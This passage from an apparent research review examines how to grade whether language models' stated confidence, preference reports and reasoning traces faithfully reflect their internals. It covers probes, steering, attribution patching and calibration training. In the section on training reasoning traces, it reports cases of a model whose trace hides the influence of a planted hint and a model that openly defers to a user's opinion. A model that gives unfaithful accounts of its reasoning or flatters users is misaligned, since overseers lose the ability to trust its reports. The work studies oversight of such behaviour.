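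- They replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from another question. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised a low one. Swaps between questions with similar ratings controlled for general disruption.
- They prevented the final colon from drawing on the question and answer, which changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%.

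These results support storage and retrieval, in which the model gathers information about its confidence at the line break in earlier layers and uses it at the colon in later ones. The researchers call this the dominant route, but the figures of 24% and 21% don't establish that it is dominant. The 21% comes from a shortened prompt. With the full instructions, blocking the direct link had no effect, perhaps because the information also travels through the tokens in between. In a reasoning model, Magistral Small, averaging out the state at the line break did not disrupt the ratings, and similar information was available towards the end of the reasoning trace.

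The experiments also leave some doubt about whether models form this estimate in ordinary use. The prompt begins by telling the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave earlier, which might lead it to evaluate that answer. Kim and Kang's experiments showed how much the text before an answer can change a reading.

Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. The researchers infer that stated confidence reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, not just how readily the model produced it. But all six summaries describe a single wording of the answer. The study did not include agreement among repeated samples, which combines different wordings and might have explained more.

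### First-order and second-order confidence

Researchers who study decisions in people and animals distinguish two accounts of confidence. In a first-order account, the signal that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation, which can indicate that the choice was wrong. If stated confidence in language models were first-order, token probability would be the natural reference for it.

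Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested the two accounts by having Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions, rate its confidence, and then judge whether each answer was right. Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers. Its stated confidence predicted which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.737), but token probabilities did not (0.481). A probe on the hidden state after the answer, combined with the output measures, reached 0.958.

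Kumaran and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that a first-order system cannot detect its own errors because the answer it chose is always the one it found most probable. The most probable answer may have a probability of only 0.3, and a system could reject every answer below 0.5. The AUROC of 0.481 is better evidence, because it shows that Gemma did not reject its wrong answers on the basis of their low probability. The 0.737 for stated confidence is harder to interpret. Rating an answer and judging whether it is right are similar tasks, so this figure partly measures how consistent the two self-reports are.

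The study of stated confidence gives more direct evidence against a first-order account. Steering, restoring or averaging the hidden state just before the answer, from which the model computes the answer's first token, did not change the confidence rating. In the abstention study, the hidden state at the corresponding position did predict stated confidence, but the model in that study had already seen four possible answers.

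All this makes token probability a doubtful reference for what Gemma means by "highly likely". But one group at Google DeepMind produced all four studies, and most of the interventions were on one model, Gemma 3 27B.

### Testing for a shared mechanism

Researchers can test whether the same parts of a model produce both its decisions and its reports about its preferences. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) developed a way to do this without scoring the content of the reports. They used the invented characters from Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, whose preferences are random weights on five attributes, and trained Qwen3-32B only on the characters' choices.

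The model learned to follow the planted preferences before it could report them accurately. At an early checkpoint, the weights inferred from its choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted weights, but at only 0.25 with the weights it reported. By a later checkpoint, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report its weights. The later checkpoint also stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. In a 14-billion-parameter model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of 40 layers produced more faithful reports than training all of them. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words.

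Their test uses a technique called attribution patching:

1. Train a small set of extra weights, an adapter, on the choices of one new character. Do this once on top of the early checkpoint and once on top of the later one, with the same data.
2. Increase the adapter's contribution in small steps from nothing to full strength while the model makes choices. At each step, estimate how much each component of the adapter contributes to the change in the output.
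3. Repeat this while the model reports its weights.
4. Compare the two lists of scores using cosine similarity.

Suppose an adapter has three components, which score 4, 1 and 0 for choices. If they score 3, 2 and 0 for reports, the similarity is 0.94, so the two tasks rely on mostly the same components. If they score 0, 1 and 4, the similarity is 0.06.

Across 32 pairs of adapters, similarity averaged 0.34 in models with faithful reports and 0.08 in models with unfaithful reports (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). As a check, the researchers switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. The unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the faithful models to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

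This is evidence that the faithful reports were grounded. But the faithful models were all built on the later checkpoint and the unfaithful ones on the early checkpoint, so the difference in similarity might come from some other effect of the longer training. The researchers also compared 100 characters using only the early checkpoint, which reported the characters' preferences with varying accuracy. Across these characters, similarity and faithfulness correlated at only 0.197, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero.

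The two groups' scores also overlap, so the test can distinguish groups of models but cannot classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues ran the test only on Qwen3 adapters, with simple preferences they had planted. They also repeated the training and the layer analysis on Gemma 4. A faithful Gemma model also stored its preferences early, but faithful reports did not lag far behind good choices.

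A shared mechanism would not guarantee an accurate report either. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with reports that correlated negatively with their choices, and the researchers do not know why. Those reports would be grounded but false if they drew on the same preferences as the choices and reversed them.

### Effects that interventions create

To show that a model uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity, but the change can affect the output through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) demonstrates this with a small artificial network. Adding the difference between two classes' average activations flips the network's decision by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input.

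A simpler invented case works the same way. Suppose a model's confident states are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and its unconfident states are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average confident state minus the average unconfident state is (0.5, 0.5). Steering by adding this difference to (1, 0) gives (1.5, 0.5). Both numbers are now positive, which never happens in a natural state. If some unit responds only when both are positive, steering could change the decision through that unit, even though the unit plays no part in ordinary decisions.

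*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about how often this happens in real models. The study of stated confidence checked for it by comparing steered hidden states with natural ones, and reports that the steered states stayed within the natural range. Its figures support this only for the weaker of the two main settings. At the stronger setting, the cosine similarity between steered and unsteered states at the line break was 0.992 to 0.994, whereas 90% of natural pairs fell between 0.998 and 1.000. Even a state within the natural range could activate a dormant route.

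The swap experiment is less vulnerable because it replaced a whole hidden state with one the model had produced for another question. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a known dormant route. Changing part of a state activates the route, but replacing the whole state does not. The swaps are therefore better evidence than the steering is that Gemma normally uses the information at the line break.

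### Different quantities for different decisions

Even perfect interventions might not identify a single quantity that the model uses. Stated confidence improved the prediction of DeepSeek's decisions by 0.043 over token confidence when the model was free to abstain, but by only 0.002 when the prompt set a threshold. In Gemma, stated confidence helped predict which wrong answers the model would reject, but not whether its second attempt would be right. The probe after the answer predicted the second attempt's correctness slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.614. The probe's direction for rejecting an answer was almost perpendicular to the direction for whether the model knew the answer, much like Miao and Ungar's directions for accuracy and stated confidence.

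A grader who adopts the proposal therefore has to specify a decision as well as a quantity. A report of "90% sure" could describe the model's readiness to answer, to reject its answer on review, or to try again. In the composer example, a researcher could look for whatever quantity made the model pass, but it might be the wrong reference if the user next asked the model to check the date.

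## What to conclude when the references disagree

Even when a researcher chooses the decision, the prompt and the moment of measurement carefully, different measures can give different numbers for the same report. There are four possible explanations. One measure may be right and the others poor substitutes for it. All of them may be imperfect measures of a single hidden quantity. The right measure may depend on what the report claims. Or the model may contain no single fact for the report to match. A researcher can favor different explanations for different reports, and evidence can count for or against each one in a particular case.

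### One measure is right

To favour one measure over the rest, a researcher needs a reason that doesn't rely on the disputed reports. Researchers have such a reason when they plant a state in the model themselves, because they know they put it there. Nobody sets a model's ordinary confidence this way. An answer key can't fill the gap, because it shows whether the model is right, not how sure it is. Checking a measure against the others doesn't help either when the others disagree with each other.

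Keeling and Street consider whether any of the usual measurements could reveal a model's credence, or degree of belief. Stated confidence is randomly sampled, so even a model with a definite credence could report a different number by chance. Agreement among repeated answers depends on the user's settings. One common setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold p. When p is close to 0, the model nearly always writes its most probable token, so its answers agree even if other tokens were almost as probable. Keeling and Street suggest setting both p and the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's learned distribution unchanged.

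They add that this removes a distortion but gives no reason to expect a credence to show up as a frequency of answers. In people it usually doesn't. Someone who is 70% sure that a composer was born in 1947 will say 1947 every time, because it is their best guess. So answers can agree perfectly even when there is a good deal of doubt.

For confidence in general, then, we have no good reason to trust one measure over the others. A narrower report can have a single right measure. If a model claims that it would repeat an answer nine times in ten, the right measure is how often it gives that answer when asked repeatedly, because that is what the claim is about.

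### Several readings of one quantity

Two measures of the same thing can disagree because both contain error. Psychologists face this problem whenever they study a trait they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. They expect different measures of one trait to correlate (convergent validity) and measures of different traits to correlate less (discriminant validity). The mood ratings that Martorell and Bianchi collected had little discriminant validity, since a model's happiness rating could correlate more strongly with its interest probe than with its happiness probe.

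Error limits how much convergence anyone can observe. The reliability of a measure is, roughly, its correlation with a repetition of itself. If two measures have reliabilities r_xx and r_yy, and their errors are independent, then

r_observed = r_true × √(r_xx × r_yy)

Suppose a model's confidence ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and a sampling measure has a reliability of 0.5. Even if both measured the same quantity, we would expect a correlation of at most √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55. If the observed correlation is 0.10, dividing it by 0.55 gives 0.18, an estimate of the correlation without measurement error, so noise alone can't explain the disagreement. For noise to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.10, the two reliabilities would have to multiply to 0.01, as they would if both were 0.1. Measures that unreliable would be useless for grading.

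Some correlations are this low, such as the one between the wording of reasoning traces and one of the sampling measures. When the correlation is moderate, noise is a more plausible explanation for the disagreement. *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* gives the example of an observed correlation of 0.50, which rises to 0.67 after correcting for reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70.

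The correction is only as accurate as the reliabilities used to compute it. In *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, static and dynamic ratings of physical attractiveness correlate at 0.70. With a reliability of 0.73 for each kind of rating, the corrected correlation is 0.96, which would make the two almost interchangeable. With another published reliability, 0.84, it is 0.83. Researchers who grade models can also choose how to estimate reliability. For a sampling measure, they can split 20 answers into two sets of ten. For a rating, they can ask for it again in a new conversation. Rewording the request the second time will probably lower the reliability and so raise the corrected correlation. Researchers should choose a procedure before they know which one favours their view.

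The errors may not be independent either. If two measures both respond to question length, that alone will make them correlate, and the correction will enlarge a figure that is already too high. A shared pattern may also reflect something other than the quantity of interest. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes this problem in benchmark scores. Statistical models that look for a few abilities behind many test results tend to find one dominant factor, which appears to reflect the size of the language model. When the measures are of confidence, differences in question difficulty can also produce a shared pattern, as they did in the pooled results of Ghosh and colleagues.

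Research on people suggests caution in assuming that different measures reflect a single quantity. *The reliability paradox* examines four tests of response control, the ability to hold back an action. Studies of how results on such tests correlate have given mixed support to the assumption, which researchers often make, that one trait lies behind them.

Treating disagreement as measurement error works better for some pairs of language model measures than for others. When an answer is a single token, its probability and its frequency among repeated samples estimate the same quantity, provided the prompt and settings match, so more samples will close the gap. More samples may not close the gap between sampled answers and a probe trained on correctness, and the average of those two measures would not estimate any particular quantity.

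### Different claims need different references

Reports that sound alike can make different claims about a model, and each claim has its own natural test.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "I would give this answer nine times in ten" | Agreement among fresh answers, at the settings that users get | A probe trained on correctness |
| "I am 90% likely to be right" | Decisions under known penalties, and a hidden-state signal that changes both the decisions and the rating | Agreement among fresh answers |
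| "I would turn this request down" | What the model does with the request in a new conversation | Its answers to a general questionnaire |
| "I chose B because of the professor's remark" | How often it chooses B with and without the remark | The token probability of B |

The claim about being right is the hardest to grade. Its faithfulness depends on the model's own estimate, which no instrument reads directly.

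A model's statement that it is "90% sure" is ambiguous. In the proposal by Yona and colleagues, it means the model would rarely contradict itself, but most users probably take it to mean the answer is likely to be correct. A researcher can remove the ambiguity by asking a narrower question, such as "If I asked you this question in ten new conversations, how many times would you answer 1947?"

If graders match references to claims, anyone who dislikes a low score could excuse it by deciding afterwards that the report was about something else. Graders can prevent this by fixing the interpretation in advance, based on the wording of the prompt and on how users read the reply.

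A more serious difficulty is that the claims are connected. If a right answer earns 1 point and passing earns 0, a model that is 90% sure should answer unless a mistake loses more than 9 points. Passing when a mistake loses only 2 is therefore evidence against "90% likely to be right", even though that claim isn't about passing. Not every measure is connected to the claim in this way, since a model can be 90% sure of a year without naming a different year one time in ten. A sensible rule is to count a measure as evidence about a claim when the claim implies something about what the measure should show. Several references can then count as evidence about the same report without being interchangeable.

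### No single fact to match

Even a precise claim may lack a definite counterpart in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about matters on which the model ought to be well informed. The point of attributing beliefs is partly to explain why the model succeeds, and only true beliefs would explain that.
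- **Coherence.** It roughly obeys logic or the rules of probability, and it doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it when producing text. In one of their examples, a model recommends taking an umbrella out in the rain. If an experimenter pushes the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use.

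A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. A badly informed model could have reasonable false beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein still choose accuracy over reasonableness as a standard because reasonableness is much harder to test. They also admit that uniformity is partly for the researcher's convenience. They cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities. They say a model might track the truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

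Their standard of coherence could provide an easy test for confidence. A model that is 90% sure a composer was born in 1947 must be at least 90% sure that she was born in the 1940s. If it reports 70% for the decade, no assignment of probabilities fits both reports. A researcher who asked only about the year would not see the problem.

Some models give conflicting signals about a single answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, had 20 models answer 524 test items, then decide whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet that it was correct. DeepSeek-R1 both withdrew and bet on 37% of its correct answers. No single level of confidence explains both choices. But DeepSeek-R1 may have misunderstood one of the instructions. Its decisions to keep an answer correlated with correctness at −0.80, so it mostly kept wrong answers and withdrew right ones, which would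 be hard to do without information about which answers were right.

On a dispositional account of belief, conflicts like this are not surprising. Being 90% sure means having certain tendencies, such as saying so, relying on the answer and accepting favourable bets on it, and no inner quantity has to underlie them. Keeling and Street describe a related view from economics, on which credences are whatever numbers make a person seem to be choosing the best expected outcome. Those numbers exist only if the person's choices meet certain conditions, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. When a model's tendencies diverge, there may be no fact about exactly how sure it is.

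Keeling and Street argue that AI researchers usually mean something stronger by a model's credence, a real state that explains what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein also doubt that behaviour is enough, because a researcher can't pay a model for a good forecast, and it's unclear whether the model would care about the money. It's equally unclear whether it would care about a penalty of 2 points. On the stronger reading, there may be nothing in the model that plays the role of a credence, in which case every precise report of one is false or meaningless.

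Even if some cases are indeterminate, other reports can still be graded. Suppose a model says it is 5% sure of an answer that has a token probability of 0.98, that it repeats in 20 samples out of 20, and that it gives even when a mistake would lose it 50 points. The report is wrong on any reasonable reading of "sure", whether or not there is a fact about the model's exact level of confidence. When the verdict is the same under every admissible reference, we don't need to choose among them. The rule about consequences limits which references are admissible. Without such a limit, anyone could create disagreement by adding a bad measure to the list.

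### The birth year again

The composer model said it was 90% sure of 1947. Its token probability was 0.62, seven of its ten samples agreed, and a probe returned 0.35. It declined to answer when a mistake would have lost it 2 points. A researcher who trusts only one measure gets a definite faithfulness score, F, of 0.80 from the samples, 0.72 from the token probability or 0.45 from the probe. The model's choice not to answer doesn't settle which measure to trust, because we would expect it to decline at either 0.62 or 0.35.

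Averaging the three numbers treats them as noisy readings of one quantity, which is of little use without evidence that the probe and the outputs measure the same thing. A simple average gives 0.56 and an F of 0.66, but it counts the model's output distribution twice, because the samples and the token probability both describe it. Combining those two first and then averaging the result with the probe gives about 0.5 and an F of about 0.6.

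If the reference depends on the claim, the researcher has to reread the prompt. If the model had been asked how often it would repeat the year, the ten samples would be the relevant evidence, though they are weaker evidence than they look. A model that repeats itself 90% of the time would still produce seven or fewer matches in ten about 7% of the time. If the model had been asked how likely the year was to be right, its decision to pass would matter more. Either the rating overstated the model's confidence, or the points did not properly influence that decision.

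If there is no single fact about the model's confidence, the researcher can still say that the 0.90 rating was too high, because it lies above all three measurements, but the error has no exact size. A rating of 60% would have been harder to judge because it falls inside their range of 0.35 to 0.70. Its F would have been 0.98, 0.90 or 0.75, depending on the measure, and nobody could say whether it was too high or too low. The four views therefore disagree more about the size of the error in "90% sure" than about its direction.

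### Training a model to match a reference

The choice of reference also affects what a model learns when researchers use that reference as a training target. The model might learn only to match that one measure. Or training might connect its reports to an internal state that several measures reflect, in which case its scores should also improve on references not used in training.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach the small model Gemma 3 4B to state in a single reply the confidence that repeated sampling reveals. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Its target confidence for a question rose with the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli trained the model only on the 1,107 questions for which its most common answer was right. The training failed, lowering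 the AUROC of the model's confidence ratings from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Almost all the targets for these questions were high, so the model had very few examples of low confidence to learn from.

In an unplanned run, Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A model trained on the same targets in shuffled order reached only 0.501, so the improvement came from the content of the targets. But nearly every rating was now 5% or 95%, and accuracy again fell by more than 7 percentage points.

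Despite the title, these targets count correct answers, which requires an answer key, rather than measuring self-consistency. If a model makes the same mistake ten times, its samples agree completely but its target is 5%. A model that learned this target perfectly would report 5% confidence in an answer it always gives, and would get an F of 0.05 against sampling consistency. The same confusion explains why Cacioli's ten-sample measure reached an AUROC of 0.999, since the measure already contained information about which answers were correct.

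The trained ratings also predicted correctness somewhat better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that wasn't used in training, so the improvement transferred to new questions. We don't know whether it also transferred to other references, because the study doesn't report whether the ratings moved closer to the model's hidden states or token probabilities.

### Gains that share a source

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, start from a problem with reinforcement learning. A model can only learn from ratings that it tries, and the three models they examined gave ratings below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Their method, CalibSFT, is a round of training that widens the range before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and set the target for each response at

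target = 0.5q + 0.5z

where q is the share of the 50 responses that are right, and z is 1 if this particular response is right and 0 if it is wrong. When 30 of the 50 are right, a right response gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. The training then uses equal numbers of responses for each target value, since otherwise most targets would be exactly 0 or 1.

On mathematics, the subject of the training, CalibSFT alone cut the calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 34.4 to 14.2 percentage points and raised the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.799. On general questions, the calibration error fell from 46.9 to 25.5 points, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model became less overconfident but worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Adding reinforcement learning reversed the drop in AUROC. With one common method, the AUROC on general questions reached 0.713 after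 CalibSFT, compared with 0.694 without it.

Wang and colleagues report that the gains hold for two other measures, which they call token probability and self-consistency. Both come from the trained rating, so they are not independent references and the result is not good evidence of transfer. The token measure uses the probabilities of the digits in the rating, not of the answer. The self-consistency measure averages the confidence stated in the responses that share the most common answer. A model that stated 80% in every response would therefore score about 0.8 on both, no matter how probable its answers were or how often they agreed. Improvement on all three measures shows that the rating improved, which the first comparison had already established.

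*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has a milder version of the problem. They reward a model that states confidence p with 2p − p² when it is right and −p² when it is wrong. If its chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. Training cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049. They also found that the hidden states had become more neatly ordered by confidence, and infer that training sharpened a signal the model already had. But they read those states at the point where the model writes its rating, and states that produce the rating would be ordered by it whether or not the model had such a signal before training. Hidden states read before the model is asked for a rating would be better evidence.

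### Training reasoning traces

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model to write traces that help an observer predict its behavior. The model answers a question that contains a hint, or "cue". A second model, the simulator, reads the trace and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. The first model learns to imitate traces that lead to correct predictions. When a trace misleads the simulator, the model tries up to ten rewrites to get a correct prediction.

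This worked well for cues. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator initially detected 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the simulator had not simply learned to report that every cue changed the answer. It also improved on cues and datasets that were not in the training data.

The improvement was much smaller for cues against an option than for cues in favour of one. Hase and Potts combine detections and false alarms in one score, the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of unaffected cases that the simulator gets right. This score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a note marking it as incorrect.

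In separate runs, Hase and Potts trained models on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking about the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw the model's answer without its trace also improved, so the model had become easier to predict without explaining itself better. They found that training on cues didn't help with these variations, or vice versa, even though both kinds of training use the same sort of reference, the model's answer to a changed question.

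Training may also change the process that a trace describes. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband had been saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model agreed with her. It mentioned her opinion in its trace, but the only reason it gave was that eating the doughnut was a minor matter. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to fit her view. The new trace reveals the influence of her opinion. But training may have replaced a process in which her opinion affected the model's judgement of the case with one in which the model openly defers to her. The trace would then be faithful to a process that training had created.

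A better test of transfer would keep one reference out of the training. A researcher could train a model's ratings to match agreement among its samples, then check them against its decisions to pass and against a probe on hidden states from before the rating. Improvement on all three would support the idea of a shared quantity, provided an input-only baseline didn't improve as much. Without that baseline, the researcher couldn't tell whether the model had only learned which questions usually produce agreement. The researcher would also have to measure every reference again after training, because training can change a model's answers and behaviour along with its reports.

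### What a study should report

A single faithfulness score doesn't show most of these choices, so a study should give enough detail for readers to see how different choices would change the score. It should name the reference and explain why the model's claim implies anything about it. "Sampling consistency" is too vague, because the result depends on the temperature, the top-p setting, the number of samples and how the judge treats refusals. The study should also give the full prompt and the point at which the researcher took the reading, since changing either can reverse a comparison. If the model's training used the same reference, or something computed from the report itself, the study should say so.

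Researchers should check that self-reports carry information before grading them. Cacioli adapts the validity scales of clinical questionnaires, which detect people who give much the same answer to everything. One of the scales flags a model that keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers. Four of the 20 models failed at least one scale. Among the other 16, the correlation between keeping an answer and its being correct averaged 0.18. The screen is a useful first step, but it passes an artificial model that keeps 80% of its answers at random, so researchers should look at the correlation as well. Because the screen tests for information about correctness, a report could match the model's internal confidence and still fail if that confidence is uninformative.

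A study should report the score of an input-only baseline next to the model's own score, especially if it claims that the model has privileged access. It should also give the reliability of both the self-report and the reference, so that readers can work out the highest correlation to expect between them.

Finally, a study should give the range of verdicts across all the references that bear on the claim. For the composer, that means reporting all three F scores instead of their average, and stating that the rating exceeded every measurement. Studies of reasoning traces should also give the range of verdicts across different readers of the traces, since readers can disagree widely about whether a trace acknowledges a hint.
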